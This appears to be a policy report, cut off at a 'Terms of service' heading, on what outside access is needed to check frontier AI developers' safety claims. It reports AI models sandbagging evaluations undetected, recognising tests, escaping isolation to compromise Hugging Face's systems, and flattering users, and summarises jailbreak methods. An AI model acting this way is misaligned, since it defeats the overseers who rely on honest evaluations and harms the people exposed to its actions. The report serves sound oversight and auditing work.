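# What external access is needed to verify AI developers' safety claims

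## What developers claim about safety and what it takes to check it

The companies that build the most capable AI models decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to train further, use inside the company or release. Each of these decisions, called a safety determination, rests on safety claims, which are statements that a model, a practice or a safeguard (such as refusal training, a filter or a monitoring system) meets some standard of safety. People outside the companies often dispute these determinations, usually without seeing the evidence behind them. They may well be right to object, but that doesn't mean they can find the mistake in the decision.

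*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" to mean confirming whether a specific claim is true. A confirmation is worth little if the developer picked the evidence or if no result could have counted against the claim. This report therefore uses the word more strictly, to mean checking a claim against evidence that the developer did not select, in a way that could show the claim to be false.

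### How a developer reaches a determination

The process starts with a safety framework, a published policy in which a developer lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. Frameworks set thresholds for these capabilities. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons.

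The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of firms that build frontier AI models, describes two stages. Internal teams first test whether a model crosses a threshold. If it does, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra in 2026 shows the whole sequence. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level of cyber capability if, for example, it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) in many well-defended real systems without human help. In August OpenAI reported that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published on 1 September, describes further tests. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known vulnerabilities. OpenAI worried that contamination had affected this result, so it built a new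 benchmark from 20 more recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. While working on these, Astra discovered two zero-days and used them. In expert-led tests it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold and delayed parts of its development and release while strengthening the safeguards. It then judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and released the model on 3 September.

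OpenAI set the threshold, chose the tests, built the safeguards and judged them sufficient. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was also rewriting its safety framework after Astra neared the Critical threshold.

The public learns the outcome mainly from system cards and risk reports. A system card accompanies a model and reports its tests and safeguards. A risk report argues how much risk a company's models pose together. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, with some redactions, and includes certain models that it uses only internally. The misalignment section of its August *Risk Report* (2026) presents a chain of eight numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that expected harm from known misalignment is low. It then lists limitations,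 including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. This format helps critics point to the claim that looks weak. A more demanding version is the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an aspiration.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If the argument relies heavily on the risk that competitors' models pose anyway, the board and a separate oversight trust must also approve. Anthropic may invite external reviewers to publish comments on a risk report, but the reviewers have no decision-making power.

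### Should developers mark their own work?

Financial pressure is the plainest reason to have outsiders check developers' safety claims. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in its public share offering of 19 November 2026, at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. Such a company loses money every week it holds a model back. Brundage and colleagues describe how this pressure reaches safety teams, who may feel pushed to narrow their work or sign off early to meet a launch date. They also note that companies in other industries have a poor record of "checking their own homework".

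Developers' safety decisions sometimes go against their commercial interests. OpenAI delayed Astra. Eleven days after its share offering, Anthropic announced that it would pause the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). These decisions are some evidence of good faith, but they don't help an outsider judge whether Anthropic paused at the right point or will resume at the right one.

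A serious argument in the developers' favor is that they know their systems best. OpenAI's own staff suspected the benchmark contamination and replaced the test, which is much easier for people who can find out what went into the training data. The Frontier Model Forum adds that outside evaluators vary in quality, that few people combine deep AI skills with expertise in biosecurity or cybersecurity, and that thorough replication is expensive. It holds that outside assessment can complement internal work but not replace it.

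This seems right about who should do most of the testing, but it gives much less support for making the same company the only judge of the results. Insiders have access but lack the credibility of a disinterested party, while outsiders usually have that credibility but lack access. Brundage and colleagues cite work by government testers at the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, who got access before release and found safety issues that developers then fixed.

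### Criticism, evaluation, review and audit

Outside criticism comes from people who see only what the public sees. The day before Anthropic's share offering, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, led a public statement about the risks the company was taking. Hiscott and Hendrycks count more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. Such criticism can show that a company's stated reasons are bad, but not that someone ran a test badly.

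An evaluator tests the model, while a reviewer examines the developer's own evidence and judges whether it supports the conclusion. One example is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do autonomously, read a private version of the report and extensive non-public data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An audit is broader. It systematically checks a company's activities, records, technology and claims against a standard, and ends with a statement of how confident the auditor is. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for grading that confidence.

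The Frontier Model Forum draws another distinction that cuts across these, between confirming a developer's assessment and testing the model by other methods. Confirmation can mean re-running the developer's tests, examining their design, or tracing the reasoning from results to decision. Each has a blind spot:

- Re-running a test may expose a scoring bug, but it needs a nearly identical model and full documentation of the original procedure, down to the exact prompts.
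- A review of the design can reveal that a "biological weapons" test really measures general microbiology, yet miss a fault that appears only when the test runs.
- A review of the reasoning can catch a developer treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence. But the reviewer is reading about the safeguards as designed, and they may work differently in operation.

All three rely on the developer's framing, so if the developer asked the wrong question, even a perfect replication will give the same wrong answer. An evaluator who uses other methods, or who attacks the safeguards as a criminal would, can find things the developer never looked for. But when such an evaluator finds nothing, the reason may be a lack of skill or time.

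The Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for models far from a dangerous threshold. This is somewhat circular, because a model's distance from the threshold is one of the results in question.

### Honest error and deception

Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, give two reasons for outside scrutiny. Developers might misrepresent what they know, as tobacco companies did for about fifty years. Or they might miss a problem, which is easy when systems can behave in so many ways and their inner workings are so hard to understand. Some cases fall between the two, because a company has reasons not to look very hard for problems.

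Anthropic's log of policy changes records an honest error. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's capabilities, such as letting it try many times and keeping the best answer. Without them, a test can produce a false negative by missing a capability the model has. Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. A competent outsider, even one who trusted Anthropic, would have spotted the gap by reading an accurate description of the method.

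Reading a company's own description does not protect against deception, because a dishonest company would falsify it. The checker needs evidence that the company cannot easily arrange in advance, such as raw logs instead of summaries, samples that the checker picks, private conversations with staff, and observation of systems while they run. This is expensive, and Brundage and colleagues say that audits able to rule out serious deception are not yet feasible. Most checking in 2026 therefore relies at least partly on the developer being honest.

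Even an honest developer could publish a false result, because the model itself can be the source of the deception. Anderljung and colleagues use the example of Volkswagen, which designed cars to meet emissions standards only while regulators were testing them. An AI model might do something similar without anyone at the company intending it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. OpenAI found this in adversarial tests, where it pushed the model to evade its monitors, and has not reported it in ordinary use.

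### Access, standing and authority

What an outsider can do about a false claim depends on their access, standing and authority. Access means being able to test the model, see information about it, consult the company's records and staff, and have the time to do so. Standing is a recognised, independent position from which the outsider can publish a finding and expect an answer. Authority is the power to compel disclosure, correction or a halt.

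A reviewer can easily have access or standing without the other. Enron's auditors could see the energy company's books, but they depended too much on its management to report the fraud, so they had access without real standing. If a developer invites a respected scientist to comment but provides only a heavily redacted risk report, the scientist has standing without access. Volkswagen's regulators had authority but did not see how the cars performed in ordinary driving.

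METR had access and considerable standing at Anthropic, but no authority. It published its disagreement about the warning threshold, though nothing in the arrangement obliged Anthropic to change its determination. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the on-site access that OpenAI gave METR and three other organisations in November 2026. That access also exists because the company offered it. Anderljung and colleagues argue more generally that whoever controls access has, in effect, a veto over the scrutiny.

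### One claim taken apart

Suppose a developer says: "this model poses low cyber risk." The claim rests on at least five premises.

1. The tests measured the model's full capability.
2. The tested model is the one in use.
3. The safeguards work as described.
4. The assessment covers use inside the company.
5. The decision followed the framework.

The argument needs all five premises to be true. Someone who is 95% sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 77% sure that they all hold (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). A false premise removes part of the reason to believe the model is safe, but it doesn't make the model dangerous. In its review of Anthropic, for example, METR expressed doubt about a threshold but agreed that the risk was low.

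The first premise is hard to verify because tests show the least a model can do, not the most. When Astra exploited two zero-days, it showed that it had the capability. Had it failed, the cause might have been inability, poor prompting, too little time, missing tools or deliberate underperformance (sandbagging), and only inability would support a claim of low risk. To show the premise false, an outsider has to get a better result than the developer did. This takes comparable tools and computing power, and a version of the model without refusals, because a model that won't write an exploit looks much like one that can't. Ideally, the outsider would also see the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before answering, to look for signs of sandbagging. The public product may not be enough, as OpenAI notes that its published results for Astra on the newer benchmark come from Daybreak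 Blue, a programme of wider access for cyber defenders, and not from the default configuration.

The second premise can become false without anyone lying. The change log in Astra's system card shows that OpenAI (2026) updated some of the alignment evaluations on 22 September. A week later it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. So within four weeks of release the model was running inside a new kind of product, and such agents may well behave differently from a model that answers one request at a time. The product's name doesn't show whether the model or its setup has changed, so an outsider would need a record that links the tested version to the one now serving users, along with its tools, filters and settings, and would need to be told whenever any of these changes.

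Outsiders can check the third premise most easily, because anyone with an account can attack the safeguards, and even one reliable way around them counts as a finding. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to trick the model into cyber misuse, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI leaves the other 8.5% to further layers: classifiers that screen traffic, stricter treatment of accounts that look risky, and offline detection of abuse. Users see little of these layers, so an outsider would need more access to check whether they work, including what the monitors flagged, how staff responded, and how many planted attacks went unnoticed.

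Public testing does not help check the fourth premise. In 2026 OpenAI's models, running with reduced safeguards in an internal cyber evaluation, got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. A claim about cyber risk that covered only released products would have missed this incident. Astra was not involved. OpenAI later built a test from the hardest tasks in that evaluation, with tempting targets nearby. In runs without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went for the targets 56% of the time and Astra never did. This result is encouraging, but it comes from the developer's own test. To challenge the premise, an outsider would need a list of the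 models running internally, details of what each can reach, the monitoring logs and the incident records. The list should include models still in training, since OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with their own protections.

To check the fifth premise, an outsider would have to know which version of the framework was in force, who signed off and when, what information they had, and who objected. Even simple facts of this kind are hard to establish from outside. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains. Staff lists and sign-off records would probably settle the dispute.

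About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third-party review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures. The reviewers are deliberately not asked to judge whether the outcomes were sound, which is often the difficult part. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". An outsider with complete records of such a decision could confirm that the right people approved it on the right date, but would still have to read their reasoning, and any dissent from it, to judge whether they had applied the threshold correctly.

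## Checking claims from published documents

System cards and safety frameworks are long and often quite candid, so readers can check a surprising amount by reading them closely. One example is OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published with a coding model in February 2026. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cyber capability, one level below Critical, and its release started a public dispute over whether the company had followed its own framework.

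### What a careful reader can find

Readers can find some problems using only arithmetic. OpenAI tested the model on 15 simulated network attacks and reports that it passed 80% of them, against 47% for an older model, GPT-5.2-thinking. But OpenAI's table has no result for the older model on four of the 15, and the 47% counts those four as failures. On the other 11, the scores are 91% and 64%, so the new model still leads, but by 27 points instead of 33. OpenAI also writes that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved a scenario called Leaked Token, but the table shows that this model failed it and GPT-5.2-Codex passed. The overall pass rates match the table, so the mistake is probably in the text.

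Missing tests are harder to spot because the reader has to know what should be there, but comparing a card with earlier ones helps. OpenAI used to report results on hacking puzzles at high school, collegiate and professional level, and now reports only the professional ones. It explains this change and also discloses that it ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in the public benchmark CVE-Bench because of infrastructure problems.

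A reader can also check whether the evidence supports the conclusion. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets past the safeguards on many different requests. OpenAI accepted the risk that someone would find a new one "primarily because discovering such jailbreaks will be challenging". Its red-teamers, people asked to attack the safeguards, found six that worked completely in 1,375 hours, or about one per 230 hours. But the UK AI Security Institute built one in about ten hours. It worked on about 78% of a set of forbidden cyber requests when given up to 200 tries per request. This makes "challenging" look too strong, at least for skilled attackers.

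OpenAI's other reason was that it expected to detect people who succeeded. Someone who sends the same forbidden request 200 times may well be easy to detect. OpenAI reports that its monitor caught 78% of hard prompts and 89% of hard responses, but it doesn't report how often or how quickly staff act on what the monitor flags. So readers can see that one part of the argument is weak, but they can't tell whether detection makes up for it.

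Safety frameworks are also worth reading this way. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins et al., 2025) compares the claims in OpenAI's framework with what the framework permits. For instance, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its recommendations. The company could therefore follow its framework fully and still release a model against the group's advice.

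### Did GPT-5.3-Codex need more safeguards?

Days after the release, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated its framework and therefore SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports both sides.

A table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists capability thresholds, the risk associated with each, and the safeguards OpenAI requires. For High cyber capability, the safeguards column includes protection against misalignment (the model itself working against its developers' intentions) for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. The risk column, however, describes what a model might do if it had cyber skills "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which OpenAI defines as the ability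 to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had always meant to require these safeguards only for models with both capabilities. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy, according to proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, responded that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

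The critics have the stronger case on the wording, but OpenAI's claim that it was ambiguous has some support. Zach Stein-Perlman read the table the critics' way in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, long before the dispute, but he qualified his reading with "probably". Another table in the framework also supports OpenAI's claim, because it lists a misalignment safeguards report as a response to long-range autonomy. The timing looks worst for OpenAI, because it announced its intended meaning in the system card of the model whose release depended on that meaning.

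The critics could also use OpenAI's own statements to show that the safeguards probably fell short if the framework did require them. OpenAI was monitoring its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, the document in which it sets out evidence that its protections work.

The dispute came down to whether the model had long-range autonomy, which OpenAI admitted it had no robust test for. The card contains some evidence that it did. The simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and government testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress after tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI had classed the model as High partly because it could not rule out that the model could automate a cyberattack from end to end, which is very close to OpenAI's definition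 of long-range autonomy. OpenAI seems to have applied two standards of proof. It added safeguards against misuse because it couldn't rule out a capability, but went without safeguards against misalignment because nobody had shown that the model had a similar capability.

None of this proves that the model was autonomous in the relevant sense. The simulated networks had no defenders who might have disrupted an attack, and OpenAI's definition also covers deceiving people where an attack requires it. To settle the question, an outsider would have needed the proxy scores, the pass marks OpenAI had set for them, and the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning, including any dissent. Ideally, they would also have run a better test on the model. Only OpenAI could provide this information and access, and only OpenAI knew how widely its staff were using the model, which bears on whether the deployment was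 "large-scale".

The argument returned in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The models reportedly operated on their own for days (Nolan, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...*, 2026), and Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now. His question was fair for the July models, but they were newer and more capable than GPT-5.3-Codex, so what they did is only weak evidence about what OpenAI should have concluded in February.

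### Missing ratings and vague thresholds

A later complaint needed less interpretation. In May 2026 OpenAI published a document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, alongside its older Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised in the new document to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyber offence, mass-casualty weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no tiers. OpenAI said it was confident it complied with the law and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. But the Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control.

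Anyone can confirm that the tiers are missing from the cards, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI assigned them and kept them private or never assigned them. Keeping them private would be a failure of disclosure, while never assigning them might mean the company had not properly assessed a danger it was warning the public about.

Vague wording can prevent a reader from checking a claim even when the facts are public. After the Hugging Face incident, several experts told Nolan that the models involved appeared to have reached the Critical cyber threshold. The framework's definition of that threshold refers to zero-days "of all severity levels". Johnston thought the models met it on a plain reading, but conceded that the zero-days they had used might not be severe enough to count. OpenAI did not directly answer at the time whether the models had reached the threshold.

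### What stays out of sight

A published score doesn't show how hard the testers tried. In OpenAI's own simulated attacks, GPT-5.3-Codex clearly outperformed GPT-5.2-thinking. But in tests by Irregular, a security company, GPT-5.3-Codex didn't beat GPT-5.2-thinking in any of the three main groups of challenges. The tasks were different, and Irregular ran at least one of the older models in different software, so the setup may explain the disagreement. Or one team may have been better at getting the most out of the model. Readers can't tell which from the published numbers.

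A reader also cannot confirm that the tested model was the released one. Irregular and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, both had a "near-final, representative version". The red-teamers who attacked the safeguards worked with older models, and OpenAI says that using the newer one could change some results "but likely not significantly". This may well be true, but a reader cannot check how much the near-final version differed from the released one.

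Omissions are the hardest problems to detect. Readers know about the six skipped CVE-Bench challenges only because OpenAI mentioned them. If a company dropped a whole test because the result was alarming, its system card could look just as complete.

Readers can sometimes spot a possible gap in a claim from its careful wording. In the February card, OpenAI described a system that monitored all internal use of Codex "using standard scaffolds" (a scaffold is the software that lets a model take actions). This left open whether other uses were monitored. In August, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring had not covered all the training and other runs in which models used tools.

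California's lawsuit against OpenAI gives some idea of how much published documents can leave out. The state sued on 16 November, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The attorney general's office says OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents, according to Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026). These are one side's claims, but if they are correct, someone who had read everything OpenAI published would still have missed about two thirds of the incidents.

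### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), published in December, is the latest edition of the broadest measurement. It scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their main model, what it can do, and how people use it. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists 13 companies. Seven, including OpenAI and Google, submitted their own transparency reports, and the index team wrote reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

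The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the two years are not directly comparable because the index changed some of its indicators and added companies. The range of scores, from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney, is more informative. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that xAI and Midjourney share no information about their models' risks or how they reduce those risks. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index scored in the middle. The index team suggests that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

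A company can score high on the index by publishing a lot, whether or not what it publishes is true. The index also covers many topics besides safety, such as training data and environmental impact.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) looks more narrowly at what companies commit to. It applies 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to 12 frameworks. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The study acknowledges that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but they limit outside checking because a company that commits to very little gives readers few promises to check.

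### What reporting standards would add

Indices count disclosures across a whole company. A reporting standard instead specifies what a reader needs to know about a single test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes one for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Its lead authors built it from a checklist of common shortcomings in model reports, and outside specialists reviewed it. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. The criteria cover:

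- the threat that the test is meant to measure, and what result would cause concern
- how the testers built and scored the test
- which version of the model they used, and how they drew out its abilities
- how well human experts do on the same test
- how the results led to the conclusion.

Parts of the GPT-5.3-Codex card already come close to this. For one test of laboratory troubleshooting, OpenAI gives the number of questions (108), explains how it made them harder, and reports that 19 scientists with PhDs took the same test. The model scored below their median of 42%. OpenAI also says it counts refusals as correct when comparing a model with a threshold, to avoid underestimating the model. These details help a biologist judge whether the test was fair.

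A standard like STREAM would also have improved the cyber and autonomy sections. For autonomy, it might have made OpenAI name all its proxy tests, give the pass marks, and explain why the results are evidence about long-range autonomy. That would have narrowed the February dispute a good deal. OpenAI would also have had to describe what changed before release instead of just writing "near-final". But STREAM so far covers only chemistry and biology, while the main disputes of 2026 were about cyberattacks and loss of control. Such a standard also improves how a company describes the tests it reports, but does much less about the tests it leaves out.

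### Would fuller disclosure be enough?

There is a good argument that detailed publication would be enough, or nearly enough, to check developers' safety claims. Publishing takes few resources and doesn't require anyone to negotiate access or sign a confidentiality agreement. It also reaches people the company would not have thought to invite. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares three model reports with the STREAM reporting standard, argues that more detail would let a wider range of experts suggest better methods. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute supports this, because a small nonprofit built a serious case almost entirely from what OpenAI had published.

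The main reply is that some evidence has to stay confidential. The public account of GPT-5.3-Codex's cyber safeguards is a summary of an internal Safeguards Report, and OpenAI left out details that attackers could use, much as Anthropic could redact METR's review. OpenAI also tests models with unpublished virology questions, because a model might learn the answers to published ones. Outsiders can't judge the questions without seeing them, so the sensible solution is to let a few qualified people read them in private.

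This reply is right about attack methods and test questions, but not about everything companies withhold. Knowing the pass mark on an autonomy test, or a risk tier between one and three, seems unlikely to help an attacker. Companies could probably have safely published most of the information that was missing in the two compliance disputes.

Some of the evidence, public or not, also needs an expert to interpret it. For example, OpenAI uses TerminalBench as one of its proxies for long-range autonomy. Judging whether it is a reasonable proxy requires someone who knows how such benchmarks fail and, preferably, can look through the model's attempts.

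Voluntary disclosure can also expose candid companies to more criticism. The Midas Project could make its case partly because OpenAI had admitted that its monitoring was limited and that it had no robust test of autonomy. A company that published a vaguer card would have given its critics less to work with. Disclosure rules can reduce this problem by setting a minimum for everyone, but a company can still meet the minimum and leave out its worst result if nobody else knows what its tests found.

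## Testing models through a public API

An outsider who suspects that a system card leaves something out can test the model themselves. Most developers sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send prompts to a model and collect its answers. This is black-box access, meaning that the tester sees only the prompts and the answers. The tester picks the prompts, so the developer has not selected the evidence.

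### What public testing has found

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users reported that it flattered them excessively. Any checks OpenAI ran beforehand had not stopped the release. *Testing the Black Box* (Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues, 2026) describes this episode and later research by Cheng and colleagues, who found that leading models approved of users' actions more often than human reviewers did, even when the actions involved deception or harm. In three experiments, a single exchange with a flattering model made people surer that they were right and less willing to repair conflicts with others.

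Outsiders have also found ways around the safeguards in released models. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists many that researchers had discovered by early 2024. Some attacks used languages that are rare in training data. Others removed a model's safety training through the company's own fine-tuning service, which lets customers train the model further.

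Black-box testing works best on flaws that show up in the model's answers, as all of these do. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, gives unlawful discrimination as another example, since inputs and outputs may be all that a researcher needs to find out whether a system discriminates. The large number of public users also helps, because some will try things the company's testers never thought of.

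### One failure against ten thousand successes

Suppose a developer says that its model never gives instructions for making a nerve agent. One transcript with usable instructions would disprove the claim, but refusals, however many, can only support an upper bound on the failure rate. If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound is about 3/n, a statistical shortcut called the rule of three.

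If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is roughly −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

If a model answers 10,000 test queries without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%, which would mean 300,000 failures in a billion uses. That figure is an upper limit, and the true rate may well be zero, but a tester can't distinguish between the two from this result. Lowering the limit to one failure in a billion uses would require three billion queries without a failure, which would take about 95 years at one query per second.

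Developers seldom claim that a model will never do something, which makes their claims harder to refute. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into cyber misuse, so one successful trick doesn't contradict the claim. To refute it, an outsider would have to send, say, 1,000 similar requests and get answers to far more than 85 of them. Even then, OpenAI could reply that the outsider's requests were harder than its own, and nobody else could check that without seeing OpenAI's requests.

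### Where the calculation goes wrong

The rule of three assumes that the test queries resemble real ones. Gorijavolu and colleagues found this hard to achieve when they tried to test health chatbots. They built simulated patients with different locations, beliefs and social circumstances, and adapted questionnaires on subjects such as vaccination. Simple factual questions produced stable answers, which masked flattery that emerged only over longer conversations. A model that answers thousands of single questions without a failure may therefore still agree with a patient who keeps playing down their chest pain.

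The failure rate measured in a test is an even worse guide to how often attackers will succeed, because they search for queries that work and reuse them instead of sending a random sample. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak may succeed almost every time, even if the product's failure rate in the test was near zero.

The trials also have to be independent. If a tester writes 100 scenarios and rewords each one 100 times, the 10,000 results may give little more evidence than 100 separate trials, and 100 trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 3%. Even 10,000 independent trials with no recorded failures only put the ceiling at 300,000 failures in a billion uses, and that ceiling doubles to 600,000 if the scorer misses half of the failures. Testers often use another AI model as the scorer because reading thousands of answers is slow, but Gorijavolu and colleagues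 warn that a model trained to be agreeable may approve agreeable answers.

The most troubling assumption is that the model behaves the same when someone is testing it. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If a model behaves badly only when it judges that nobody is testing it, running more tests that it recognises won't reveal the problem. Public testers have an advantage here, because they can disguise a test as ordinary work and their prompts don't share the style of the developer's own tests. But they usually can't read the model's reasoning to check whether it recognised the test.

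### What safeguards hide

Anyone who tests a model through a public API is also testing the safeguards around it. When the system refuses to help with a cyberattack, the refusal may come from the model's training, a filter on the prompt, or software that blocks the answer. Longpre and colleagues point out that outsiders have trouble telling these apart.

Two models that refuse every question about making a virus more dangerous may look identical through the API, even if one contains very little knowledge of virology and the other contains a great deal but has a filter that blocks the questions. If a criminal steals the second model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model), they can run it without the filter or account monitoring and train away any remaining refusals. For this reason, a comment submitted to NTIA argued that auditors need resources to simulate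 the access a thief would have.

Public testing is much better for checking the claim that a product does not help attackers than the claim that the underlying model is incapable of helping them. For the second kind of claim, developers often test versions that the public can't use. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 gives some of these results as the highest score among several internal versions, including ones without safeguards. Reporting the highest score is a sensible way to avoid underestimating the danger, but nobody can reproduce these scores through the public API.

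### Rate limits and hidden reasoning

Even a modest test can be hard to run. Companies limit how many queries an account can send, and their consumer apps use bot detection, CAPTCHAs and device fingerprinting to keep out automated traffic. An API is easier to test at scale, but it may not behave like the app, which may draw on a user's location, account history or earlier conversations. Gorijavolu and colleagues could not find out which of these affected the answers or reset the system to a clean starting point. When two simulated patients got different advice, the cause might have been personalisation or chance.

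More time and money won't give an outside tester access to a model's hidden chain of thought. A model might refuse because it recognised a dangerous request, misunderstood a harmless one, or suspected a test. Its reasoning would offer clues about which, though not proof. Some companies guard this text closely. The public Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March invites people to report outputs that reveal proprietary information about its models' reasoning, and treats them as flaws. OpenAI has a commercial reason to protect this text, but outside testers would want it as evidence.

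### Which model answered?

Abraham and Bucknall use the term "silent updates" for changes that developers make to a released model, its instructions or its filters without telling anyone. They examined nine companies that sell API access to their own models and found none where an outsider could match the model now answering queries to the one in the published safety tests.

Model names often don't show whether a public API serves the same version that the developer tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while its API offers dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The card doesn't specify which dated version produced the results. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. Anthropic came closest to solving this problem, because it names a fixed version and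 states that it tested the final one. But customers still have to trust Anthropic that the API runs this version with the same filters and instructions.

If a researcher reports a harmful answer in March and the company can't reproduce it in April, the researcher may have made a mistake, the company may have fixed the flaw, or an unrelated change may have hidden it. A test that found no problems also goes out of date when the model changes. Researchers have developed cheap methods for detecting unannounced updates by watching for shifts in a model's answers. These methods can show that something changed, but usually not what changed or whether it affects safety.

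Better records are technically possible. Replicate, a company that hosts models, labels each version with a content hash, a code computed from the version's files that changes whenever they do. Testers can record the hash and later request the same version, although they still rely on Replicate to report it honestly. Abraham and Bucknall also propose requiring companies to retest a model when its capabilities jump, update its documentation when its behaviour drifts, and log any change to components such as filters. They acknowledge that a company could keep behaviour steady on the prompts used to measure drift while it changed on others. Still, a log of filter changes alone would help a good deal, since only two of the nine companies flagged safety-relevant changes in their release notes.

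### Terms of service

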